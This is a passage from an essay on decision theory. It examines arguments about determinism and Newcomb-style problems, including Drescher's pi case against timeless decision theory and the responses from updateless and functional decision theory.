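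1. P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H). If her hand goes up and D is true, then the world in 1900 was in a state from which D leads to her raising her hand, so H is true too.
2. P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H). Raising her hand is worth *M* × P_up(H), and keeping it down is worth *M* × P_down(H) + *T*. If she should keep it down however large *M* is compared with *T*, then H cannot be even slightly more probable on the supposition that she raises it.
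3. P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not-D). If her hand stays down, H and D cannot both be true, because together they entail that it goes up.
4. Therefore P_up(D) ≤ P_down(not-D).

The left side of the last line is the probability that she is right if she affirms D, and the right side is the probability that she is right if she denies it. So affirming D is no better than denying it, which contradicts *Bet*. Step 2 relies on the causalist's commitment to two-boxing. With prizes of a million and a thousand, two-boxing requires only that P_up(H) exceed P_down(H) by less than a thousandth, but the argument for two-boxing does not depend on the size of the prizes.

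Elga adds a smaller result about the rule P_A(S) = P(S) itself. The agent is certain that she affects neither D nor H, so the rule applies to both. If she is 90 per cent confident of D, her probability for H must be at least 0.9 by step 1 and at most 0.1 by step 3. The same contradiction arises whenever her probability for D is above one half, so nobody who thinks a deterministic theory more likely than not can apply the rule to both the laws and the past.

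Each premise has critics. Evidential decision theorists readily reject *Two-box*, as do those who follow Dorr in letting the past vary. Elga notes that they can excuse the odd verdict by pointing to the agent's odd concerns, since hardly anyone cares about a proposition like H for its own sake. James Joyce denies that the agent faces a genuine choice if D is true, because only one option was ever open to her. He infers that she should compare her options on the assumption that D is false. Kment replies with an agent who is almost sure of determinism and must bet for or against it. If she bets for it, she wins a million dollars if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses a million if it is true and wins one dollar if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should consider only the case in which determinism is false, and so bet against it, risking a million dollars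 to win one.

Perhaps the agent should suppose her acts differently in different problems, holding the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she faces a Newcomb problem. Elga sees no obvious general rule for which to hold fixed, especially in a case that combines both kinds of problem, and does not choose among the possible solutions.

### Beliefs that change during deliberation

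Elga's proof assumes that the agent has the same beliefs in both problems. Fusco replies that the agent's beliefs will have changed by the time she acts. Fusco relies on Brian Skyrms's version of CDT, in which an agent who leans towards an act becomes more confident that she will perform it and revises her other beliefs to match.

In Fusco's example, an agent lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can either stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor left $10 for her in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. From long habit, she begins 75 per cent confident that she will stay, and therefore equally confident that the money is in Hoboken. Under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, which further raises the value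 of staying.

In a second problem, the predictor paid $20 into her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and she can collect $5 in Secaucus if she goes. Going is $5 better whatever the prediction was, so she leans towards going and becomes more confident that the account is empty. She starts both problems with the same beliefs but ends them with opposite ones.

Fusco holds that the same thing happens in Elga's two problems. When the agent bets on D, she becomes confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In the Newcomb problem, she becomes confident that she will keep it down, and therefore that H is false. Elga has shown that no single set of beliefs supports both choices, but the agent makes each choice with a different set. If she faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up to a third problem. Keeping her hand down is then no longer better in every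 case, unless *T* is worth more to her than being right about D, so CDT need not recommend it.

This deals with the main proof, but apparently not with Elga's smaller result, which needs only one problem. Fusco accepts the rule P_A(S) = P(S) and that D and H cannot both be true if the agent's hand stays down. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident of D and has almost decided to affirm it. She is then at least about 90 per cent confident of H. If she holds H fixed and supposes that her hand stays down, D must be false with a probability of at least about 0.9. Denying D then looks at least as good as affirming it, however sure she is that she will affirm it. Fusco declines to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different had the agent acted otherwise, and maintains that the agent can deliberate well without an answer. It is hard to see how the agent could work out the value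 of the rejected act without that answer.

### Holding each fact fixed, but not both together

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow defends two claims that seem obvious separately but not together. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

Gallow uses a bet to show how much the first claim helps a causalist. The agent offered the bet is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever occurs.

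| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

The agent should obviously take *a*. But suppose a different choice would have required a miracle. If she takes *a* and gets $10, she must think that with *b* there would have been a miracle and she would have got $11. If she takes *b* and gets $1, she must think that with *a* there would have been a miracle and she would have got nothing. Either way, *b* looks a dollar better, so CDT recommends it. A second bet has the same payoffs but depends on whether the initial conditions were *c*, as the agent is certain they were. In that case, CDT wrongly recommends *b* if a different choice would have required a different past. If both of Gallow's claims are true, CDT recommends *a* in both cases.

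To keep both claims, Gallow has to give up a standard principle about counterfactuals. According to this principle, if Q and R would both be true if you did something, then anything they jointly entail would be true too. The same laws and initial conditions entail the same choice, so the principle implies that you would have made the same choice even if you had chosen differently.

Gallow drops the principle by deriving counterfactuals from causal models much like Pearl's graphs and requiring that the variables in a correct model can take every combination of values. One model can contain the choice and whether there is a miracle, and another can contain the choice and the initial conditions. No correct model contains all three, because there is no possible world where the agent chooses differently with the same initial conditions and no miracle. So each of Gallow's claims is supported by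 a model, but their conjunction is not, and on this theory it is neither true nor false. This also puts the theory outside the scope of Elga's proof, which requires P_A to assign a probability to every combination of D and H.

An example from Thomas McKay and David Johnson makes the principle's failure less strange. You leave a coin untossed. You had no way to make it land heads and no way to make it land tails, so you had no control over the truth of "it does not land heads" or of "it does not land tails". But you did have control over the truth of their conjunction, because you could have made it false by tossing the coin.

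Gallow's theory does not determine what CDT recommends when a single bet depends on both the laws and the initial conditions. Suppose that *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle *and* the initial conditions were *c*, and that the other payoffs are as before. Gallow thinks it really is unclear what the agent should do here. Anyone persuaded by the two simpler bets will find that hard to accept, because the agent is just as certain as in those bets that *a* pays $10 and *b* pays $1.

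### Ruling out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept Lewis's counterfactuals but hold that some of the true ones are irrelevant to choice. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99 per cent likely. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she will not bet. Under ordinary CDT, the bet is worth nearly $9,900 to her, although she could win the car only if a law of nature failed. Sandgren and Williamson call betting in that hope wishful.

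Under their theory, Selective CDT, the agent first crosses out, for each option, any outcome that she is certain would violate the laws. She then rescales her probabilities so that the rest add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. For Simone, betting is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth nothing. Suzie crosses out winning Bet 1 and losing Bet 2, which leaves her a choice between losing a dollar and gaining one. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent does not know that any particular outcome would violate the laws, so she crosses out nothing and takes both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory secures two-boxing in every version of the problem. Elga, too, treats Selective CDT as a way of rejecting *Two-box*.

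Kment objects that the crossing-out is too coarse, and adds a coin to Suzie's bet to show why. Someone tossed the coin yesterday, out of her sight, and it had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. If she raises her hand, she wins a dollar if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins a dollar if P is true and the coin landed tails. P is false if she raises her hand, so she wins only with heads, with probability 0.4. P is true if she lowers it, so she wins with tails, with probability 0.6. She should therefore lower it. But it is lawfully possible to win or lose with either act, so Selective CDT crosses out nothing. It assigns raising her hand a value of 0.6*p* + 0.4 and lowering it a value of 0.6*p*, where *p* is her probability for P, and so recommends raising it.

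Selective CDT was also never meant to be enough by itself to handle bets on the laws, and Williamson and Sandgren propose two further repairs for them in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One redescribes the problem so that its terms refer to the same things in every imagined case. The other adds impossible worlds to Lewis's account, so that the nearest world in which the agent acts differently can have exactly our past and laws, even though that past and those laws together rule out the act.

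Kment prefers a single theory for both kinds of bet. On this theory, an act's value depends on what happens in possible worlds where the agent performs it and every fact her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. Those facts include the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the whole past. Under determinism, no such world exists for an act she will not perform, so Kment adds that the agent should assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. If raising her hand is compatible with them, P is false and Suzie loses a dollar. If lowering it is compatible with them, P is true and she wins a dollar. With the coin added, the theory gives the correct values, 0.4 for raising her hand and 0.6 for lowering it.

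In Newcomb's problem, Kment's theory agrees with EDT if the agent is certain that unaffected facts determine her choice, and with CDT if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two valuations. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent reliable and she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that her choice is determined, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that it is not, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

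This creates an abrupt jump in what an agent should do. She might believe that the past and the laws give one of her options a chance of 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999, and in each case she should take both boxes. Once she is certain that they determine her choice, she should take only one. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because what matters is how probable the million is if a given act is compatible with the unaffected facts, and that probability changes abruptly when she becomes certain. This explains where the jump comes from, but a two-boxer will still want to know why the last ten-thousandth of a chance should matter so much.

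Kment's theory also sometimes recommends denying a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is probably true. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that the deterministic theory is true, with a probability of 0.6 that it is true and determines that she denies it, and 0.1 that it is true and determines that she affirms it. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it is false and her answer is left to chance. When she assesses affirming it, she sets aside the first possibility. This leaves 0.1 that the theory is true and 0.3 that it is false, so affirming it has a one-in-four chance of being right. When she assesses denying it, she sets aside the second possibility. This leaves 0.6 that the theory is true and 0.3 that it is false, so denying it has a one-in-three chance of being right. On Kment's theory, she should therefore deny it. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it conflicts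 with *Bet* as Elga states it.

### How far mathematical facts are like laws

Drescher's pi case has much the same structure as these bets. The visible million and the digit of pi are both causally independent of the choice, and if the predictor followed its rule correctly, together they settle what the agent does. Suppose she sees the million and is 90 per cent confident that the digit is not zero. If she then supposes that she takes both boxes, she cannot keep both beliefs while trusting the predictor, just as Elga's agent cannot keep her beliefs about D and H. But she could give up her trust in the predictor instead, since a predictor can make a mistake, whereas a deterministic theory and a complete state of the world logically entail the choice.

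The replies to Ahmed and Elga are harder to transfer to mathematical facts, because they mostly rely on the fact that the laws and the past could have been different. When Lewis and Dorr imagine another choice, Lewis can use a possible world where a neuron breaks our laws, and Dorr can use one where the universe began slightly differently. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so an agent who lets a digit of pi vary has to reason with a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose "if" clause is impossible. Williamson and Sandgren also use impossible worlds, but they do so to keep the laws and the past as they are. Imagining another choice requires an impossible world only if the laws and the past are both held fixed, whereas any change to a digit of pi requires one.

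The formal tools also cause trouble. Elga and Kment attach probabilities to sets of possible worlds, which, like the usual axioms of probability, leaves no room for an agent who is unsure of a digit. Gallow's causal models require every value of a variable to be possible, so they cannot include a variable for a digit that, for all the agent knows, could be any of ten numbers. Kment's way of deciding which facts count as unaffected comes closer to what is needed. Under determinism, the laws together with yesterday's complete state are true in exactly the same worlds as the laws together with tomorrow's, but Kment counts only the first combination as unaffected by today's decision. A notion this fine-grained could also be used to distinguish one mathematical truth from another.

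The causalist's rule needs less adjustment. The agent's choice cannot affect a digit of pi, so if she can assign a probability to the digit at all, the rule requires her to keep that probability the same whichever box she supposes she takes. She must then let either the money she can see or the predictor's accuracy vary with the supposed choice.

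## Can choosing a box settle a digit of pi?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) cannot use the causalist's rule to keep the digit of pi fixed. In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent lets the contents of the box vary with her choice, although she cannot cause them. She needs another way to tell which facts vary with her choice, and Yudkowsky's first attempt made the digit vary too.

According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a TDT agent treats her choice as determining the result of her own computation and the results of other computations that depend on it. The other computations matter because a predictor might run a quite different program that always gives the same answer as the agent's, as two makes of calculator do. Yudkowsky conceded in the same post that the theory was still incomplete where one computation depends on another or is only imperfectly correlated with it. Drescher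 asked what "dependent" meant and responded to the answer with the pi case.

### The simulation and the digit

*A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* describes a problem with three computations. C is the agent's decision, which takes everything she has observed as input and outputs an action. D is the predictor's infallible simulation of her, which returns true if she would take only the large box on seeing a million dollars in it. E returns true if the *i*th digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks *i* at random from numbers so large that she cannot compute the digit, so even after it tells her *i*, her best estimate of the probability that E returns true is 0.1.

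The predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if exactly one of D and E is true. Logicians write this condition as D xor E, where "xor" is short for "exclusive or".

| On seeing the million, she would | Digit is not zero (E false) | Digit is zero (E true) |
|---|---|---|
| take one box (D true) | large box full | large box empty |
| take both boxes (D false) | large box empty | large box full |

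Some commenters suspected that these rules were inconsistent. One thought the simulation would run forever, because it would need the box's contents as an input before it could determine them. But the simulation can start from a full box whatever the real one will contain, because D concerns only what she would do if the box were full. Others thought an agent who sees the million and takes both boxes would prove the predictor wrong. But the predictor would have foreseen this and filled the box anyway because the digit is zero.

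By Yudkowsky's test, D depends on C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output, given the mathematics we have worked out so far. In the simplest case, we can infer D's exact output from each output that C might have, for all we know. The simulation in Newcomb's problem easily passes this test. If the agent supposes that she takes one box, she can infer that the simulation showed her taking one box, which is how a TDT agent gets the million.

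But the digit passes the same test:

1. The agent sees the million, so she knows that exactly one of D and E is true.
2. She supposes that C's output is "one box". The simulation is infallible, so D is true, and therefore E is false.
3. She supposes instead that C's output is "both boxes". Then D is false, and therefore E is true.
4. She can infer E's exact output from either output of C, so E depends on C in the neatest way.
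5. TDT requires her to change whatever depends on C when she imagines changing C. So she imagines a digit that is zero if she takes both boxes and some other number if she takes one.

Drescher supposes that the agent badly wants the digit to be zero. Under TDT, she should take both boxes to make it zero. The extra thousand dollars would be reason enough to take both, since the million stays where it is in both cases she imagines, but the strong preference makes the mistake easier to see. Drescher considers taking both boxes for this reason obviously wrong, because the agent has no choice about the digit.

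One commenter thought the problem was only verbal. In Yudkowsky's sense, the acidity of water "depends" on a litmus test because the result lets us infer the acidity. The commenter considered this usage odd but acceptable for a technical term. Drescher replied that the term's meaning determines what TDT alters along with the choice, so an odd meaning leads to a bad decision.

### Counting the winners

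Another commenter was willing to accept TDT's advice. Suppose that E flashes a green light when the digit is zero, and that the agent badly wants to see it. Once she has seen the million, she knows she will see the flash if she takes both boxes and miss it if she takes one, so it is hard to see why she would take only one.

Drescher answers by imagining many trials, each with a different agent and a different *i*, where every agent badly wants her digit to be zero. Suppose 1,000 of the agents would take one box on seeing the million and 1,000 would take both. The digit is zero for about 100 agents in each group, so the two-boxers see the green light no more often than the one-boxers. But about 900 of the one-boxers get the million, and only about 100 of the two-boxers do.

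The objector replied that the agent has already seen the million, so she should compare herself only with the others who have seen it, about 1,000 in all. The 900 one-boxers in this group leave with $1,000,000 and a digit that is not zero. The 100 two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and a digit of zero. In the ordinary transparent-box problem, no two-boxer sees the million, so an agent cannot choose to be a two-boxer who has it. Here such two-boxers exist, and they do better than anyone else. The objector asked why taking both boxes isn't just choosing to be one of them.

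Drescher answered that she is not, if the large box would probably have been empty had she taken both, even though she can see that it is full. He added that the ordinary transparent-box problem raises the same question, and chose not to discuss it again there.

The answer is fair, but it means that the trials cannot settle the dispute. Counting all 2,000 agents already assumes that the million can vary with the choice, while counting only the agents who see it already assumes that it is fixed. It is more useful to consider the agents individually. Each of the 100 two-boxers who see the million has a digit of zero. If she had been disposed to take one box, and the predictor had picked the same *i*, her digit would still have been zero and her box would have been empty. Each of the 900 one-boxers who see the million has a nonzero digit, and with the same *i* she too would have found an empty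 box if she had been disposed to take both. So nobody who sees the million would have done better with the other disposition, and nobody would have had a different digit. The 100 two-boxers therefore have nothing to regret, but two-boxing on seeing the million is still a bad policy because it pays only when the digit is zero, which is unlikely.

This comparison holds the digit fixed, so someone who denies that the agent should hold it fixed will not accept the comparison. But the objector has not explained how picking up a second box could affect *i* or pi.

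A causalist who treats the visible million as fixed also takes both boxes, but only for the extra thousand dollars, and she does not expect her choice to affect the digit. Comparing how much one-boxers and two-boxers end up with would probably not change her mind, since it does not change Schwarz's in the plain transparent-box problem.

The argument also requires the predictor to pick a new *i* for each trial. If every trial used the same *i*, the digit would be zero in all of them or in none, and either all the two-boxers or all the one-boxers would find the million. The 90 and 10 per cent would then describe only how confident an agent should be before she knows the digit, and repeating the trial would never produce those proportions.

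### A graph of mathematical facts

Yudkowsky agreed that the case exposed an unfinished part of TDT and suggested two ways to finish it. One was to build a complete directed graph of mathematical facts, with arrows showing which facts make others true. An agent could perform surgery on this graph much as Pearl does on causal graphs. In the pi case, arrows would run from D and from E to the fact that exactly one of them is true. If the agent changed D, that fact would change but the digit would not.

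This fits the common intuition that if the agent had decided differently, D xor E would have been different and the digit would have been the same, rather than the reverse. Yudkowsky shared the intuition but could not say what justified it. D is the output of a definite program on a definite input, so it is as constant as the digit, and changing any one of these facts makes a model as inconsistent as changing another.

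The arrows can't be derived from ordinary logic, because "A or B", "if not A then B" and "if not B then A" are equivalent, and none of them makes A prior to B. Drescher asked what the arrows would represent, if not inference, and what would prevent them from forming a cycle. He accepted that Pearl's methods might extract a graph without cycles from an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements, but he doubted that counterfactuals about mathematics in general make sense.

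He also asked why anyone who had such a graph would use it only to find out what depends on C. The agent could use it to solve her whole problem, by working out whether she would get the million if C's output were "one box" and whether she would get it if the output were "both boxes", and then picking the better option. Dai said this was basically how the first version of updateless decision theory worked. He later reread the discussion and still did not see why TDT needed anything more.

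### Facts learned by looking in a box

Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, which treats a mathematical fact differently depending on how the agent learned it. The agent inferred that exactly one of D and E is true, rather than proving it, because she saw money in a box and believes that the predictor filled it according to D and E. So her graph should contain a node F for the contents of the box, with arrows into it from the simulation and the check on the digit.

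Suppose she now imagines taking both boxes. She sets C to "both boxes" and infers that D is false, because D simulates C. The simulation on the predictor's computer therefore gives a different result, and she recomputes F from that result and the old value of E. The arrows run only from E to F, so the digit stays the same. If the digit is not zero, she has to imagine an empty box, which is the answer Drescher wanted.

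Yudkowsky then tried to state a general rule, and its final wording appears in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*. Under it, an agent working out counterfactuals should keep mathematical knowledge "in the causal graph rather than the logical knowledge base" if she learned it by observing something that descends from her decision or from anything her decision logically implies. Her other mathematical knowledge stays in the logical knowledge base, where inferences can run in any direction.

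The idea behind the rule is that a choice does not control a fact if the two are correlated only because someone has already computed the choice. Yudkowsky remarked that without such a limit, "the magic of xor" would correlate the choice with the price of fish or whether it is raining. A predictor could arrange this by filling the box only if exactly one of "she takes one box" and "it is raining" is true. By the original test, an agent who saw the million could then make it rain by taking both boxes.

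Drescher did not think that learning a mathematical fact by reasoning really differs from learning it by observation. Suppose an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture you gave it is true. You could say that you learned this by mathematical reasoning, which the computer did for you, or by looking at a screen. If TDT disqualified facts learned from a screen, it would make even worse mistakes, because an agent could not use a computer's results to work out what depends on her choice.

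He then constructed a version of the pi case in which the agent never sees the money. Let U be the program that describes the whole universe, including its laws and initial conditions. The predictor deduces from U that the box will contain a million dollars, and tells her so when it explains the rules. This is a theorem about U, and she can rely on it without looking in the box. More simply, one could regard the universe as a computer that works out the consequences of U, in which case every observation is a product of mathematical reasoning. Another commenter similarly argued that if the agent knows the program for the entire set-up, facts about its past are facts about that program, and are as logical as any others.

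Yudkowsky's final wording handles the first two examples better than Drescher's objections suggest. Under that wording, the test is whether the agent's observation is downstream of her decision, not whether she learned the fact by looking or by reasoning. A theorem prover working on an unrelated conjecture is not downstream of her decision, so she can treat its result as ordinary mathematics. The predictor's briefing is downstream, because the predictor had to simulate her before it could say what would be in the box. So the theorem about U belongs in the causal graph, and she should not use it to infer that a different choice would mean a different digit.

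The rule is circular, though. TDT needed a test of dependence to decide where to draw the arrows in its graph. The new rule applies only to things that descend from the decision, and an agent can't identify those until she has drawn the arrows. When Drescher pressed this point, Yudkowsky distinguished two-way inference from one-way causation. On this picture, the agent keeps her mathematical uncertainty in one place, where inferences run both ways, and builds a one-way graph of physical events on top of it. This clarifies the proposal but leaves open how to recognise a dependence between computations. Yudkowsky could only hope that the rule was a special case of something more elegant.

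### When the inference confirms itself

Even an agent who has drawn all the arrows in her graph correctly faces a further difficulty. She knows she should hold the digit fixed, but she does not know what it is, and her best evidence about it is her own choice.

Once she sees the million, her reasoning supports whichever choice she expects to make. If she is sure she will take one box, she concludes that the digit is not zero. With the digit held fixed, the large box would have been empty if she had taken both, so she is glad to take one. A commenter who knew he was a one-boxer reasoned this way and expected to live happily with the million. If she is instead sure she will take both, she concludes that the digit is zero and that the large box would have been empty if she had taken only one, so she is glad to take both.

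An undecided agent is less likely to get stuck taking both boxes. Suppose that, before looking, she thought she was equally likely to take one box or both if she saw the million. Seeing it then leaves the probability of a zero digit at 0.1, and she calculates that taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both about $101,000. Taking both would look better only if she had been at least about 90 per cent sure beforehand that she would do so. The repaired theory therefore gives Drescher's answer to most agents, but an agent who was already confident that she would take both boxes can follow it and still take both.

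In another case, which Yudkowsky thought should have no solution, each choice gives you a reason to make the other. You have to pick red or green, and you learn that a simulation of you with the same information picked the wrong colour and was shot. If you are going to pick green, the simulation picked green too, so green is wrong and you should pick red. But if you are going to pick red, the same reasoning leads you back to green. You can't alter which colour is wrong, yet your opinion about it changes whenever you change your mind. Drescher thought this less mysterious than it sounds. The two colours are equally bad on the information available, so you might as well toss a coin and stop deliberating.

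### Choosing before looking

Wei Dai's solution to the pi case does not need a graph. Dai first set out the approach that became UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The problem there is how a decision algorithm should choose its output when it has access to its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, containing all its memories and sensory inputs. Under UDT, the agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an output to every input it might receive. It then looks up the output that the best policy assigns to the input it has received.

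Dai wrote the pi case as a "world program", which calls S wherever the agent or a simulation of the agent makes a decision. It runs as follows:

1. Set E to 1 if the *i*th digit of pi is zero, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set D to 1 if S would take one box on the input "box contains $1M", and to 0 otherwise.
3. If D and E differ, run S on the input "box contains $1M". Pay $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,001,000 if it takes both.
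4. If D and E are the same, run S on the input "box is empty". Pay nothing if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both.
5. If E is 1, add a billion.

The billion (10⁹) represents how much the agent wants the digit to be zero. When the box is empty, she should take both boxes, because the simulation doesn't cover what she does in that case. That leaves two policies to compare.

| Policy on seeing the million | Digit not zero (probability 0.9) | Digit zero (probability 0.1) | Expected payout |
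|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001,000 | 100,900,100 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,001,000 | 100,101,000 |

The agent should therefore take one box when she sees the million. The billion contributes 100,000,000 to both expected payouts, because the digit is equally likely to be zero under either policy. The difference of 799,100 comes entirely from the boxes, and it would be the same however much she cared about pi.

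An agent using TDT's original test sees the million, lets the digit vary with her choice, and expects 1,000,000 from one box and 1,001,001,000 from both. The UDT agent has the same values and knows the same rules, but she does not use her input while she compares policies, even though she has received it. She does not take it as known that exactly one of D and E is true, so she cannot infer anything about the digit from her choice. She checks what the best policy assigns to "box contains $1M" only after she has found that policy.

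UDT also favours one of the two self-confirming choices. Each makes sense to an agent who already expects to make it, but the one-boxing policy gets the million nine times as often. This recommendation depends on the probability of E. If E were instead true when the digit is *not* zero, its probability would be 0.9. Leaving the billion aside, the one-boxing policy would then be worth $100,900 and the two-boxing policy $901,000. An agent who sees the million should in that case take both boxes, although she still cannot influence the digit. One-boxing is the better policy whenever the probability she gave E before looking is less than about one half.

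What an agent concludes can depend on how someone has turned the story into a program. Dai's program for the red-and-green case had the simulator fix the right colour in advance and deliver its message only if the simulated agent went wrong. Always naming the same colour is then the best policy, and it saves the agent whenever that colour happens to be right. A different program defines the wrong colour as whatever the simulated agent picks on hearing the message. Under that program, every fixed policy gets the agent shot. (A commenter noticed that she could still survive half the time by letting a quantum measurement pick the colour, unless the simulator has made special arrangements for people who try this.)

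In the pi case, Drescher described Dai's solution as elegant and agreed with its answer. But he worried that calling S in both the prediction and the choice might already assume what UDT should have worked out.

### A game that rewards the inference

One commenter proposed repairing TDT by barring the agent from using empirical evidence when she works out what follows from her choice. She could still use mathematical proofs, and she would add whatever she had proved to a causal graph and then reason as CDT does. This solves the pi case, because she can connect her choice to the digit only by relying on the visible million, which is empirical evidence.

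Another commenter replied with a game where the ban costs the agent money. She picks a number C from 0, 1 and 2. A computation that she cannot carry out has produced a hidden number E, also 0, 1 or 2, and a perfect predictor has forecast her pick as D. A display shows F = (E − D) mod 3, where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3, so 4 mod 3 and −2 mod 3 are both 1. She wins 10^((E + C) mod 3), which is 1, 10 or 100.

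If she refuses to infer anything about E from the display, all three picks look equally good. If the three values of E are equally likely, each pick is worth 37 on average.

She can do better by noticing that D will match her pick. Suppose the display shows 0, which means E equals D. For each number she might be about to pick, she can work out E and then the pick that would win 100.

| If she is going to pick | then E must be | and the winning pick is |
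|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the display shows 0, picking 1 is the only self-consistent choice. The same reasoning gives 2 when the display shows 1, and 0 when it shows 2. In general, she should pick C = (F + 1) mod 3, which wins her 100 every time.

She doesn't win by forcing the hidden number to suit her pick, though it can look that way. We can see this by comparing her with an agent who always picks 0 and is given the same hidden number.

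| Hidden number E | Display if she picks (F + 1) mod 3 | Her pick | Her winnings | Display if the agent always picks 0 | That agent's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 |

When E is 0, it is 0 for both agents, but they see different displays because the predictor expects them to pick differently. The successful policy changes which F appears for a given E, so the agent always gets a display she can use.

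So the agent must be able to infer the hidden number E from the display and her own pick, even though she should not imagine that another policy would have changed it. Yudkowsky's repair lets her believe whatever the display and her pick together imply about E, and still hold E fixed when she considers how a different pick would have turned out. With this method, (F + 1) mod 3 is the only pick she will not want to revise. A UDT agent reaches the same policy more directly. She assigns the three possible values of E the same probabilities under every policy, and finds that this policy wins the highest possible amount for each value.

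The game counts against the ban but not against TDT's original test. An agent who holds the display fixed and lets E vary with her pick will calculate that (E + C) mod 3 equals (F + 2C) mod 3. This is also largest when C = (F + 1) mod 3, so she makes the right pick even though she is wrong about what would have happened if she had picked differently.

A reader asked whether the game was well defined, since the predictor has to forecast the agent's response to a display that depends on the forecast. The commenter who devised the game answered that for every value of E, some display is consistent. This is true of the winning policy and of any policy that ignores the display, but not of every policy. Suppose an agent picks 0 on seeing 0, 2 on seeing 1, and 1 on seeing 2. Then F plus her pick is always a multiple of 3, so no display allows a correct forecast when E is 1 or 2. A complete set of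 rules would have to cover that case, but no other policy could beat the one that wins 100 every time, because no payout exceeds 100.

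## Does being told of a correlation give the agent control over the fact?

In Drescher's pi case, the agent learns about the digit from a box that the predictor filled partly because of the digit. Yudkowsky later devised a problem in which the predictor does not influence the fact the agent cares about most, and only a visible coincidence connects that fact to the agent's choice.

A small box holds $1,000, and a large transparent box holds a number. The agent may take the large box or both. A bank pays her $1 million if the number in the large box is prime and nothing if it is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). A predictor that is right 99.9 per cent of the time puts a prime in the large box if it expects her to take only that box, and a composite number if it expects her to take both. A separate lottery draws a number at random and pays her $2 million if that number is composite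 and nothing if it is prime, whichever boxes she takes. Today the number in the large box and the lottery number are both 1033.

In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, the agent has played a few thousand times before, so an occasional match between the predictor's number and the lottery's is not suspicious. The predictor knew the lottery's number in advance and is just as reliable when the numbers match. The agent has two minutes and no calculator, and a runaway trolley will hit her if she tries to factor 1033. Yudkowsky chose the problem's name as a joke, but later thought it might be apt because the case tempts so many kinds of reasoner to take both boxes.

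### Why CDT and EDT agree

A CDT agent cannot change either number, so she regards both payments as settled and takes the extra $1,000.

An EDT agent expects to gain far more than that. If she takes both boxes, the predictor very probably foresaw it and showed a composite number. The lottery has drawn the same number, so she has very probably won $2 million.

| | 1033 is prime | 1033 is composite | Expected payout |
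|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $2,001,000 | $2,000,000 |

The expected payouts are calculated using a 0.999 probability that the number is prime if the agent takes one box, and a 0.999 probability that it is composite if she takes both. One commenter chose to take both boxes but admitted that the premise sounded absurd, because it meant that a decision could influence whether a number is prime.

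CDT and EDT also agree in the transparent-box problem, but there the EDT agent's choice is no evidence about money she can already see. Here she can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so her choice is still excellent evidence about that, and this evidence leads her to take both boxes.

FDT recommends taking one box. Under this theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, an agent who imagines choosing differently changes all and only the things that subjunctively depend on the output of her decision procedure. They write the rule in a form close to that of CDT. Let *V* be the agent's utility, *x* what she has observed, *P* her probabilities and *G* her graph of what depends on what. Each theory picks the act *a* that maximises an expected value:

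CDT: E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

A CDT agent sets her physical act and takes her observations as given. An FDT agent sets the output of her procedure for the input *x*, and she uses her observations only to identify which output to set. So the FDT agent does not take it as given that both numbers are 1033.

In her graph, arrows run from her procedure to the prediction and from the prediction to the number in the large box, but no arrow runs to the lottery. So when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a different, composite number in the large box, without having to imagine that 1033 has different factors. The lottery's number, and therefore her chance of winning the lottery, is the same whichever option she imagines. This leaves an ordinary Newcomb problem, and she takes one box.

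The arrows are easy to draw here because the story describes how each number came about. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding them, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a less obvious case, in which a lesion that causes cancer affects a person's decision rule and not only her desire to smoke. It argues that FDT should still recommend smoking, because what other people with the same rule decide makes no difference to her. It then moves to a predictor that makes one prediction for all participants, and then to Newcomb's problem, and asks one-boxers at which step they stop agreeing with CDT. A functional decision theorist would presumably stop at the last step, the first at which the prediction depends on her own procedure.

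### Two policies for matching numbers

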